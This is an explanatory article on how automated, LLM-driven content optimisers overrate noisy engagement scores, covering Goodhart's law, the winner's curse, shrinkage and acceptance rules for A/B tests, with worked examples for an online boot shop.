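# Over-optimisation of noisy engagement scores by automated content optimisers

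## How the optimisation loop works and what its score measures

An automated content optimiser is a program that repeatedly rewrites a piece of content, such as a headline, advertisement, web page or chatbot reply, and keeps the versions that get the best response. The response is measured by engagement that a website can count, usually clicks or purchases. Marketing teams ran this cycle by hand for years. Language models can now write the variants and read the results, so software can run the cycle without a person.

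The measured response can rise from round to round while the real result stays the same or gets worse. One reason is that counts from a limited number of visitors are partly luck, so a program that keeps the texts with the highest counts is partly selecting for luck. The other is that clicks are only a proxy for what a business or a reader wants, so a text can earn more clicks while serving both less well.

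### One round of the loop

Take an online shop that sells walking boots. Its home page gets 10,000 visitors a day, and 2% of them click on the headline, "Waterproof boots for wet hills". That 2% is the headline's click-through rate. One round of optimisation goes like this:

1. A language model receives the current headline, along with the results of earlier ones, and writes a replacement. The headline in use is the incumbent and the replacement is the challenger.
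2. The site assigns each visitor at random to one of the two headlines. This is an A/B test, and each group of visitors is an arm. The randomness matters: if the challenger ran only on Saturdays, it would get the credit for Saturday's shoppers.
3. The site counts the clicks in each arm. After a day, with 5,000 visitors per arm, the incumbent might have 100 clicks and the challenger 108.
4. An acceptance rule settles whether the challenger replaces the incumbent. The simplest rule is greedy acceptance, under which any higher score wins, by however little. 108 beats 100, so the shop has a new headline.
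5. The program goes back to the first step and tries to beat the new headline.

Some real systems test dozens of challengers at once, and some send more visitors to the leading variant while the test is still running. In *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing*, Feng, Dai and Gao (2025) automate nearly all of the loop. A language model writes both versions, a second learned component picks which one each user sees, and clicks and purchases serve as the reward.

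### Cheap variants, scarce visitors

*TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) describes an advertising agency that often needs weeks to produce a set of candidate adverts and then days or weeks more to test them. A language model can produce the candidates in minutes, but testing takes as long as before because people still have to look at the adverts. The paper therefore argues that designers of these systems should now use evaluations sparingly. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) reached the same view from a system deployed at Meta.

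Analysis has also become faster, which increases the risk of false positives. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) run an AI assistant for people who interpret A/B tests. In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, they warn that the hours of analyst time once needed to search for a favourable result had limited such searches. With the assistant, checking another metric or time window takes seconds, and every extra check on the same visitors is another chance to find a gain that isn't there.

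Content can be generated automatically, but nobody has found a comparable way to supply the visitors needed to test it. *A/B Agent* (2026), which automates changes to industrial recommendation systems, used 10% of live traffic in each round of experiments and compared it with a control group of the same size. Kang and Yoganarasimhan simulated the audience in their advertising experiments, using language models as consumers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) derives the conditions under which such a test gives the right answer about humans. It can do so if the experimenter calibrates the simulated responses against real ones and certain assumptions hold, but those assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would save the most. Feng and colleagues tested their system on recorded advertising clicks, but such records can't replace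 live visitors because they contain no reactions to new text.

So the shop can have a thousand new headlines by lunchtime, and it still has 10,000 visitors a day to try them on.

### Target, proxy and score

It is easy to run together three different things that the shop might call the headline's "performance".

The target is what the shop or its customers actually want from the headline, say lasting sales to people who end up with boots that suit them. The proxy is the measurable quantity that the program optimises in place of the target. Here it is the click-through rate, understood as the long-run share of visitors who would click. The shop never sees this number directly. It sees an engagement score, which is the share of clicks among the visitors who happened to turn up during the test:

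score = proxy + sampling noise

More traffic reduces the noise in the engagement score but does not make the score a better proxy for the target. Even a test with ten million visitors would only give a very precise measurement of the proxy.

### How much of the score is luck

If each visitor clicks with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the standard error of the score over *n* visitors is

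√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true rate. For *p* = 0.02 and *n* = 5,000, it is √(0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0020, or 0.20 percentage points, which is a tenth of the rate itself. About 95% of scores fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a headline with a true rate of 2% will usually score between 1.6% and 2.4%. The challenger's 108 clicks give it a score of 2.16%, well within the range expected of a headline no better than the old one.

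Small samples can produce large errors. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) discusses a published test in which a new web page appeared to raise the purchase rate by 337%. The old page had 3 buyers among 82 visitors and the new one had 12 among 75. The old page's rate was 3.7%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. The three researchers had worked on tens of thousands of tests at large companies and had never seen a real improvement anywhere near that size.

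Comparing two headlines is noisier than measuring one because both scores vary by chance. The standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.20, or 0.28 percentage points. If the challenger is 5% better, with a true rate of 2.1% against 2.0%, the gain is 0.10 percentage points, about a third of that standard error. In a one-day test, the challenger would score below the other headline roughly 35% of the time.

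How many visitors would the shop need? By convention, testers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists, and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. (That 80% is the test's power.) To meet both conditions, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the power. Writing σ² for *p*(1 − *p*) and δ for the difference, this means δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/*n*), and solving for *n* gives

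*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²

visitors in each arm. This is the rule of thumb that Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, recommend. For the shop's 5% improvement it gives 16 × 0.0196 / 0.001² = 313,600 visitors per arm, or two months of traffic for a single comparison. Because δ enters as a square, halving the improvement quadruples the bill:

| Relative improvement | New click-through rate | Visitors per arm (rule of thumb) | Days at 5,000 per arm per day |
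|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.80% | 4,900 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.20% | 78,400 | 16 |
| 5% | 2.10% | 313,600 | 63 |
| 1% | 2.02% | 7,840,000 | 1,568 |

A one-day test is therefore good for detecting improvements of around 40%, which hardly ever happen. *Power Analysis is Essential* reports that gains are typically below 1% and rarely above 2% or 3%, based on reviews of thousands of experiments.

A large gain measured in a small test can mostly disappear when the test is repeated with more traffic. In 2023 Dipayan Biswas, Annika Abell and Roger Chacko reported that rounding the corners of elements on a web page raised clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three commercial websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each. They estimated gains of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none clearly different from zero. Some of the discrepancy could be real, since the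 websites differed from the original one, but that is unlikely to explain an effect a hundred times larger.

Better experimental designs can reduce the traffic a test needs in some settings. Gupta and Maji (2026), in *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, do this by concentrating traffic on the actions where the old and new systems disagree. This helps when two recommendation systems would show most people the same items, but it helps the boot shop much less, because switching between its two headlines changes what every visitor sees.

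### When the proxy is wrong

Now suppose the language model proposes "Boots up to 70% off", and that the shop does have one discontinued pair at that price. Suppose also that more people click, but that many of them leave on seeing the other prices. Per 100,000 visitors, with invented but unremarkable numbers:

| Headline | Clicks | Share of clickers who buy | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterproof boots for wet hills" | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
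| "Boots up to 70% off" | 2,600 | 3% | 78 |

The new headline's higher click-through rate in this table is not due to chance, so any acceptance rule based only on clicks should accept it. More traffic would strengthen the evidence for it.

Counting sales instead of clicks would require a very large sample, because sales are rare. By a similar calculation to the earlier one, the shop needs about 10,000 visitors per arm to detect the rise in clicks, which takes two days of traffic. To detect the fall in sales, it needs roughly 300,000 per arm, which takes two months. A loop that chooses between versions every few days will therefore detect the rise in clicks but miss the fall in sales. Larger businesses can have the same problem. Even with millions of users, Kohavi and colleagues lacked the statistical power to tell whether rounded buttons changed purchases or revenue.

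A proxy can also be reliable on average but fail for particular users. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for scoring how far a proxy metric can be trusted, checks for this by examining user segments separately. The discount headline might do no harm among bargain hunters but drive away regulars, and a single overall click-through rate would combine the two groups.

### Goodhart's law

The general principle comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a pattern observed in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone trying to use it for control. Clicks and sales may have risen and fallen together for years while nobody was trying to raise clicks, but that relationship may not survive once a program starts choosing headlines for their clicks.

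Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which it can break down:

- *Regressional.* Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the error in that measure. Of twenty equally good headlines, the one with the highest score is the one that drew the luckiest visitors.
- *Extremal.* Pushing the measure to extreme values leads into territory where the old relationship no longer holds. Among past headlines offering 5% to 20% off, bigger discounts brought both more clicks and more sales, but "90% off everything" brings clicks from people who then suspect a scam.
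- *Causal.* Acting on the measure does nothing for the target if the action bypasses whatever connected them. Headlines naming the shop's most popular boot went with high sales because people already wanted that boot, and putting its name above a page of other boots gets the clicks without the sales.
- *Adversarial.* Somebody else with different goals exploits the measure. A copywriter on a bonus per click sets a bot to click on her own headline.

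Regressional error is the one type of error that nobody can avoid entirely, because every usable measure is inexact. It includes more than sampling noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the measure equals the goal plus a random error, which could come from a short test or from a lasting difference between clicking and buying.

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, caution that each of these labels needs evidence of its own mechanism, not just a symptom. If the shop's clicks rise while its sales stay flat, all four explanations fit. To tell them apart, the shop would need more evidence, for instance from running the winning headline again on new visitors or checking the click logs for bots.

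*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where further optimisation of the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. It proves that which one occurs depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. For the shop, the danger is the occasional headline that is far better at getting clicks than at selling boots. Such headlines may be rare, but a program that tries thousands of variants and keeps the top scorer is likely to find them.

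### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Manheim and Garrabrant use "overoptimization" for all of these failures together. It is worth splitting the word in two, because the remedies differ.

In overfitting, the shop measures the quantity it wants to know, the click-through rate, but gets a misleading estimate from its sample. The headline scored well with Tuesday's visitors and will do worse with later visitors. A larger sample would have prevented the mistake, and a second test on new visitors exposes it.

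Over-optimisation, in the narrower sense, means the program has pushed the proxy, here clicks, so far that further gains in it no longer help the target, or harm it. The rise in clicks is real and will appear again in every new sample, so to catch the problem the shop has to measure something closer to what it wants, such as sales, returns or repeat custom.

One headline can suffer from both overfitting and a mismatch between the score and sales. Suppose "Boots up to 70% off" scored 3.0% in its first test, but its true rate is 2.6% and the old headline's is 2.0%. Of the apparent gain of 1.0 percentage point, 0.4 is overfitting and will vanish when new visitors arrive. The other 0.6 will last as long as the headline is used, but it comes with 22 fewer sales per 100,000 visitors.

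## Why the best-scoring variant is usually overrated

Suppose the boot shop stops testing headlines in pairs and tests ten at once, with 5,000 visitors for each, which takes five days. The program keeps the headline with the highest score and logs that score as its click-through rate. The logged figure will usually be too high. Each score taken alone is right on average, but picking the highest one introduces an error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the person who most overestimated the prize's value.

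The proof is short. Take the headline that is truly the best of the ten. In any run of the test, the highest score is at least as high as that headline's score, because that headline is one of the ten. In some runs it is higher, because a worse headline got lucky. So if the shop could repeat the test many times, the highest score would average more than the best headline's own score, which averages out to its true rate. With *x* for scores, μ for true rates and E for the average over repetitions:

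E[ max(*x*₁, …, *x*₁₀) ] ≥ max(μ₁, …, μ₁₀)

On average, the highest score among the headlines is at least as high as the best headline's own average score. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because the maximum is a convex function. The two are equal only if no other headline has any chance of scoring higher than the best one.

Smith and Winkler (2006) gave the effect its other common name in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, in which an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If three options have the same true value, the highest estimate will on average be 0.85 standard errors too high. Smith and Winkler suggested that the resulting disappointment may be one reason managers distrust such analyses.

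The problem shrinks slowly as the differences between options grow. When neighbouring options differ by one standard error, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of her choice by 0.54 standard errors on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.

### Ten identical headlines

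Suppose ten headlines all have a true engagement rate of 2%. With 5,000 visitors per headline, the standard error of each score is 0.198 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected score is therefore 2 + 1.54 × 0.198 ≈ 2.3%, an apparent lift of 15% over headlines that are equally good.

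| Identical headlines tested | Expected highest score, in standard errors above the true rate | Apparent lift |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15% |
| 30 | 2.04 | 20% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 32% |

The lift grows slowly down the table only because every headline gets its own 5,000 visitors. At that rate, testing a thousand headlines would take 500 days of the shop's traffic. A shop that can produce variants easily but has few visitors is more likely to split the same number of visitors among more variants. If it divides the original 50,000 among 100 headlines, each gets 500 visitors and can expect 10 clicks. The luckiest headline will typically get 18 or 19, which looks like an improvement of 80% or 90%.

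### Shrinkage

Real headlines differ, so suppose their true rates are normally distributed around 2%, with a standard deviation, *s*, of 0.1 percentage points. A good headline, one standard deviation above the average, has a true rate of 2.1%.

The scores now vary both because the true rates differ and because of noise. The noise is independent of the true rates, so the variances add: *s*² + *e*² = 0.0100 + 0.0392 = 0.0492, which gives a standard deviation of 0.222 points. The highest of ten scores will on average be 1.54 × 0.222 = 0.34 points above the average headline, a lead of 17%.

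How much of the lead is real? Think of a scatter plot of many headlines, with the score on the horizontal axis and the true rate on the vertical one. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores. A score is a true rate plus independent noise, so the covariance is just *s*², and the line is

expected true rate = average + *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) × (score − average)

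The fraction in the middle is the shrinkage factor. Here it is 0.0100 / 0.0492 ≈ 0.20, so about a fifth of the winner's measured lead of 0.34 points is real and the rest is luck. The real lead is about 0.07 points, or 3.5% of the base rate.

With normal distributions, the line gives the exact expected true rate at every score, including the highest. Picking the winner requires no further correction, because once the average and the spread are known, the other nine scores add no information about this headline.

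The factor rises with traffic, from 0.02 with 500 visitors per headline, where the score is nearly useless as a forecast, to 0.51 with 20,000.

Smith and Winkler proposed the same kind of Bayesian adjustment and called it "disciplined skepticism". In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls co-writing a paper with much the same analysis a year after theirs. Other researchers have cited Gelman's paper three times in twenty years, which he attributes partly to its dull title.

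In practice, the shop doesn't know *s*. It can estimate *s*² by taking the variance of its scores and subtracting the part that sampling noise explains, a method called empirical Bayes. Ten headlines are far too few for this. In the example, close to 40% of ten-headline tests would produce scores that vary less than noise alone predicts, and the shop would conclude that its headlines don't differ at all. Even with 300 past headlines, the standard error of the estimate would be about 40% of *s*². A new shop will have to use a figure from somebody else's tests or guess.

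### When shrinkage changes the ranking

If every headline had the same number of visitors and the shop uses one average and one *s* for all of them, shrinkage pulls every score towards the average by the same fraction, so the order stays the same. The headline that scored highest still has the highest expected true rate, and the shop should still choose it if it has to choose one of the ten. Its forecast falls from 2.34% to 2.07%.

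With unequal noise, the order can change, as *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a walk-through of Smith and Winkler's argument, points out. Compare two headlines from the same shop:

| Headline | Visitors | Score | Shrinkage factor | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 2.8% | 0.02 | 2.02% |
| B | 20,000 | 2.3% | 0.51 | 2.15% |

Headline A has a much higher score, but B is the better bet because its score comes from a larger sample. Systems that send extra visitors to the leading variant routinely produce unequal samples. An incumbent that has run for months has, like B, far more data than a challenger with one good day, so comparing their raw scores favours the challenger.

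Different priors have a similar effect. If the shop knows from experience that small rewordings rarely matter and new offers sometimes do, it should shrink the scores of rewordings more than those of new offers.

### Forecasting the winner and choosing it

A shop that says "we picked the winner and it disappointed us" could be describing several errors. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate three quantities:

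- The *selective* winner's curse is the winner's score minus the winner's own true rate.
- The *global* winner's curse is the winner's score minus the true rate of whichever variant is really best.
- *Regret* is the true rate of the best variant minus the true rate of the winner.

The winner's score cancels when one curse is subtracted from the other, which leaves the identity

selective curse − global curse = regret

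In the shop's test of ten headlines with different true rates, the winner scores 2.34% on average, but its true rate averages 2.07%. The highest true rate among the ten is expected to be 2 + 1.54 × 0.1 = 2.15%. On average, the winner's score therefore exceeds its own true rate by 0.27 percentage points (the selective curse) and the highest true rate by 0.19 points (the global curse). The winner's true rate is 0.08 points below the highest (the regret).

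Regret depends only on which variant the shop deploys. Customers would click just as often whether the shop logged the winner's rate as 2.07% or 50%. A correction that improves the forecast without changing the choice therefore leaves regret unchanged, and one that makes the choice less reliable increases it.

A test overstates the winner's score most when the wrong variant wins. Xu, Qian and Gao (2025), in *MUSE*, give a formula for the winner's bias conditional on which of two variants came out ahead. For a headline at 2.1% against one at 2.0%, with 5,000 visitors each, the formula gives an overstatement of about 0.08 percentage points if the better headline wins and 0.15 if the worse one does, because the worse headline needs more luck to win. Xu and colleagues use this to plan how much traffic each variant should get. Their design compromises between fairly even groups, which help identify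 the winner, and sending more visitors to the likely winner, which helps estimate its effect.

### Which correction works when

Berman and colleagues compared about ten ways of dealing with the curse in simulated tests of two variants, with between 20 and 100 participants in total and 20,000 repetitions of each set-up. Apart from shrinkage, the main ones work like this:

- *Sample splitting* picks the winner on a random half of the visitors and measures it on the other half. This removes the selective bias, at the price of choosing with half the data.
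- *Cross-fitting* does the same and then swaps the halves, and averages the two measurements.
- *Bootstrap correction* draws many artificial samples from the recorded visitors and picks a winner in each. It works out how far those winners' scores exceed the corresponding scores in the original data, and subtracts the average excess from the real winner's score.

The best method depended on the size of the true gap between the variants, which they express as Cohen's *d*, the gap divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes:

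| True gap (*d*) | Least bias against the winner's own true mean | Least bias against the best variant's true mean | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected scores |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores | Uncorrected scores |

These values of *d* don't carry over directly to a website, because the simulated tests were tiny. The winner's curse depends on the size of the gap relative to its standard error, which varies with sample size. The shop's gap between 2.0% and 2.1% has a *d* of only 0.007. With 5,000 visitors per arm, that is 0.36 standard errors, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.07 in a 100-person test. The shop therefore belongs near the top row, where correcting the forecast matters most.

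The last column shows why the uncorrected winner is so often the right one to deploy. For two variants whose true rates differ by Δ, expected regret is Δ multiplied by the probability of choosing the worse one. In the shop's case that is 0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036 points. If the shop uses half its visitors to choose a variant and the rest to make an unbiased forecast, the probability of a wrong choice rises to 0.40 and the regret to 0.040. The split gives the shop a better forecast to record, but slightly increases expected regret in every test.

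Berman and colleagues also ran a simulation with up to ten variants, calibrated to tests on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. In this simulation, 82% of variants had no effect. The base rate was 63%, and the non-zero effects had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, so it was a much easier setting than the shop's. Uncorrected scores again gave the lowest regret for every number of variants. Cross-fitting gave the least biased forecasts with few variants, while shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number grew.

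An accurate forecast still matters when switching headlines costs money. If a designer has to redo the page, for example, a real gain of 3.5% may not cover the cost, even if a gain of 17% would. But bias correction usually makes an estimate more variable, and Berman and colleagues warn that this can leave a manager unable to tell whether the challenger is worth deploying.

### Adding up a year of launches

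A company that runs many tests will eventually add up the measured gains from the changes it launched that year to estimate their total effect. Lee and Shen (2018) studied this sum at Airbnb in *Winner's Curse*. The sum includes only changes that the company launched because their measured effects were high.

The expected overstatement can be calculated one test at a time. If a change has true effect *a*, the test has standard error σ, and the company launches whenever the measured effect exceeds a bar *b*, then the test adds on average

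σ × φ( (*b* − *a*) / σ )

to the overstatement, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. Suppose a company tests 100 changes that all do nothing, with a standard error of 0.5% each, and launches those more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. It will launch two or three of them, and the expected total of its reported gains is 100 × 0.5% × 0.058 = 2.9%. The true total is zero. Lee and Shen's method estimates the overstatement by plugging in estimates for the unknown true effects, then subtracts it from the sum, with a bootstrap to supply the confidence interval.

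*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) notes that the upward bias in the winner's score persists even with infinitely many experiments, so long as each has a finite sample. Ordinary noise averages out across experiments because some errors are positive and others negative, but picking the highest scorer leaves an upward bias in every experiment.

*Overcoming the winner's curse* (Kessler, 2024), a paper from Amazon, shows that adding up effects at face value can substantially overstate what a product group has achieved and distort how a company divides resources between groups. A team that tests on small samples would tend to look better than it is. Kessler proves that the total of the shrunken estimates has no such bias, even after selection. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the company's prior beliefs about the distribution of true effects are correct.

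### What happened when companies repeated their tests

The direct way to measure the winner's curse is to test the winning change again on new people. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) did this for four web-design patterns with published success stories: rounded buttons, faster pages, the coupon-code field and a "sticky" button that stays on screen as the visitor scrolls. They ran eight tests with a median of 2.4 million users.

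All eight estimates were substantially smaller than the published claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Kohavi and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that many of the original tests had less than 50% power. In such tests, the true effect is smaller than the smallest estimate that counts as significant, so every significant result in the right direction must overestimate it.

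Those eight tests started from other people's claims, which probably reached print because they were striking. A company's own experiments are a fairer sample. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, had 167 experiments at Meta that the company had run twice, with the same change and a new sample. They used the second result to judge three ways of reading the first:

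| Estimate from the first test | Average distance from the second result |
|---|---|
| Face value | 0.128% |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.112% |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.101% |

Hybrid shrinkage reduced the average error by 21%. The improvement in predicting true effects was probably larger, because no method could have predicted the noise in the second tests. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in a shorter first version of the paper, report that the uncorrected 90% intervals had 92% coverage, against 91% for both kinds of shrinkage. In these experiments, then, shrinkage improved the estimates but barely changed the coverage of the intervals, which was already close to 90%.

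The hybrid method is meant for cases where most changes do almost nothing and a few do a lot. Ordinary shrinkage cuts every effect by the same fraction, which shrinks the rare large effects too much. The hybrid method also shrinks effects towards zero, but it replaces *s*² in the shrinkage factor with (*x*² + *s*²)/4, where *x* is the measured effect, so large effects keep more of their size. Suppose *s* is half a standard error. Ordinary shrinkage turns a measured effect of 2 standard errors into 0.4 and one of 6 into 1.2. The hybrid method turns them into about 1.0 and 5.4.

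A lucky score could increase its own credibility. Ordinary shrinkage did better than the hybrid method, as expected, in simulations where the true effects were normally distributed and the prior was correct. When the simulated effects included enough extreme values, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction, while the hybrid method still did better than no correction. Meta's 167 pairs look more like the simulations with extreme values. To choose between the two methods, a team would need many past tests to estimate how often its headlines produce a real outlier.

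Both methods assume that each test concerns a different change. Mudd and colleagues give the counterexample of a team that tests one change to a recommender system several times and estimates its effect using only the tests that passed the launch criteria. The true effect is the same in every test and only the noise varies, so shrinkage alone no longer removes the bias. The team needs an explicit correction for the results it left out.

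## How large a measured gain should be before it is accepted

Suppose the boot shop goes back to testing one challenger at a time, now with 10,000 visitors per arm. The test takes two days, and the difference between the two click-through rates has a standard error of 0.20 percentage points. The challenger finishes 0.15 points ahead. The shop would adopt it under greedy acceptance but not under a conventional significance test. Neither rule uses what the shop knows about rewritten headlines in general.

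Here are five possible rules, with *x* for the measured gain and *e* for its standard error:

| Rule | Accept the challenger if | Inputs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | *x* > 0 | The two scores | Accepts many useless or harmful changes |
| Significance test (5%, one-sided) | *x* > 1.645*e* | Scores and *e* | Rejects most small improvements |
| Bayesian threshold | *x* > −μ*e*²/*s*² | Scores, *e*, and the mean μ and spread *s* of true effects | Needs a record of past tests |
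| Select, then confirm | It wins on one half of the visitors and again on the other half | Scores on each half | Each half is noisier than the whole |
| Anytime-valid test | Accumulated evidence reaches a preset bar, at any moment | Every result in order | Needs more data than a test of fixed size to detect the same gain |

For the shop, the significance test sets the threshold at 1.645 × 0.20 = 0.33 points. A challenger that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of passing.

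### The Bayesian threshold

Let the true effects of the shop's challengers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. By the same shrinkage argument as for the ten headlines, the expected true gain after a measured gain of *x* is

μ + *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²) × (*x* − μ)

The shop should switch whenever this is positive. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives *x* − μ = −μ(*s*² + *e*²)/*s*², which is −μ − μ*e*²/*s*². The μ on each side cancels, leaving the threshold

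*x* = −μ*e*² / *s*²

Suppose the average challenger is slightly worse than the incumbent, with μ = −0.05 points, and *s* is 0.10. The threshold is then 0.05 × 0.04 / 0.01 = 0.20 points. The challenger that finished 0.15 points ahead has an expected true gain of −0.01 points, so the shop should keep its old headline.

Under these assumptions, about 31% of the challengers are truly better than the incumbent. A shop that could identify them perfectly would gain an average of 20 clicks per 100,000 visitors per test.

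| Rule | Challengers accepted | Average change in clicks per 100,000 visitors, per test |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 41% | −3.2 |
| Select, then confirm | 21% | +1.3 |
| 5% significance test | 5% | +2.0 |
| Bayesian threshold | 13% | +3.0 |

The shop would do better to stop testing than to use greedy acceptance. Even the Bayesian threshold achieves only about 15% of the possible gain, because two days of traffic provide so little information.

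The threshold moves a good deal when the assumptions change:

| Situation | μ | *s* | *e* | Threshold (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Better proposals | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Proposals neutral on average | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| More varied proposals | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Less varied proposals | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
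| Four times the traffic | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Greedy acceptance is the best rule when proposals are neutral on average. More variety among proposals lowers the threshold because a large measured gain is more likely to be real. In the row with less variety, the threshold is four standard errors, so the shop would accept almost nothing and might as well not use traffic for testing.

Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, prove the same result for a single A/B test and note that there is no reason for the 5% convention to be optimal. In their worked example, a firm with 1,000 branches tests an innovation that it expects to lower revenue by 5%, give or take 5%. The best threshold is between 0.29 and 0.57 standard errors, depending on the cost of testing, whereas the 5% convention requires 1.645. Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues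 (2021) also found the 5% rule far from optimal in real experiments in Amazon's supply chain, and recommended setting the level empirically.

μ and *s* are hard to estimate. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) is a practical guide to using a company's past experiments for this, but those experiments have to resemble the next one. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In pilot runs on one task, sorting questions by the type of answer they seek, the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points on average, while later rewrites lowered it by 9.4. A single μ for both stages would be badly wrong. Likewise, the shop should be readier to replace a hastily written headline than one that fifty alternatives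 have already failed to beat.

If μ is positive, the threshold is negative, and the formula accepts a challenger that measured slightly worse. This is correct when μ is correct. But one version of Hu and Tang's rule estimated *s* from the loop's own short history, the estimate fell to zero, and the rule kept accepting measured losses because of an outdated positive μ. They then added a requirement that the measured gain be positive.

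### Several challengers and an unlucky incumbent

When the shop tests several challengers against one incumbent, all the comparisons share any chance error in the incumbent's score. If the incumbent happens to be shown to people who seldom click, every challenger looks better than it is.

Hu and Tang give the formula for this case. Write *a*² for the noise variance of the incumbent's score and *b*² for that of each challenger's score, so that *e*² = *a*² + *b*². With *K* challengers whose measured gains average *m*, the expected true gain of a challenger that measured *x* is

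μ + *s*²/(*s*² + *b*²) × (*x* − *m*) + *s*²/(*s*² + *b*² + *Ka*²) × (*m* − μ)

Suppose four challengers each finish 0.25 points ahead of the incumbent. Any one of them, tested alone, would pass the threshold of 0.20. But when all four finish that far ahead, the expected true gain of each is −0.02 points, so the shop should reject all four. A bad two days for the incumbent is a more likely explanation than four good headlines in a row.

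Measuring the incumbent again, or giving it a larger arm, reduces *a*². If the shop knew the incumbent's true rate exactly, the threshold for a single challenger would fall from 0.20 to 0.10 points. The shop can't get this benefit from the incumbent's old score, because the winner's curse has probably inflated it and it comes from visitors on other days.

### How the rules did on recorded decisions

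Hu and Tang compared these rules on decisions from runs in which language models had written up to four rewrites per round. They had scored every rewrite on 600 test questions. For each decision they drew a small random sample of those questions, let the rule decide on it, and used other questions to measure what the decision was worth. The table gives the average change in accuracy per decision, in percentage points:

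| Rule | 16 questions | 128 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | −0.47 | +0.50 |
| 5% significance test | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| Select, then confirm | +0.06 | +0.55 |
| Anytime-valid test | +0.02 | +0.43 |
| Bayesian threshold, with μ and *s* from a pilot | +0.28 | +0.66 |

With the smaller sample, always choosing the truly best rewrite, or none when all were harmful, would have gained 1.40 points. The Bayesian figures cover six of the seven settings because one had no pilot. In those six settings, the Bayesian rule beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points with 16 questions and by a barely detectable 0.08 points with 128.

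Most of the Bayesian rule's advantage came from accepting fewer rewrites. With 16 questions, greedy acceptance accepted a rewrite in 44% of decisions and the Bayesian rule in 8%, but 59% of the rewrites the Bayesian rule accepted were harmful, about the same share as for greedy acceptance. When the pilot came from a different task, the Bayesian rule did no better than the ordinary 5% test. These results are for single decisions on freshly drawn questions, and the advantage did not carry over to whole runs.

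### Why peeking breaks an ordinary test

The significance test assumes that the shop checks the result once, after the planned number of visitors. A program can check every hour and stop the test as soon as the difference is significant.

If two headlines are equally good, a two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time with one look. With ten equally spaced looks, the rate rises to about 19%, and half of those false alarms favour the challenger. The program stops as soon as chance pushes the difference past 1.96 standard errors, so later visitors can't correct the mistake. Ten independent tests would give a false alarm 40% of the time, but the rate is lower here because each look includes all the visitors from earlier looks.

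The more often an ordinary A/B test is checked while it runs, the closer its false-alarm rate gets to 100%. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports this result from a simulation of 10,000 tests in which both arms had the same 10% conversion rate.

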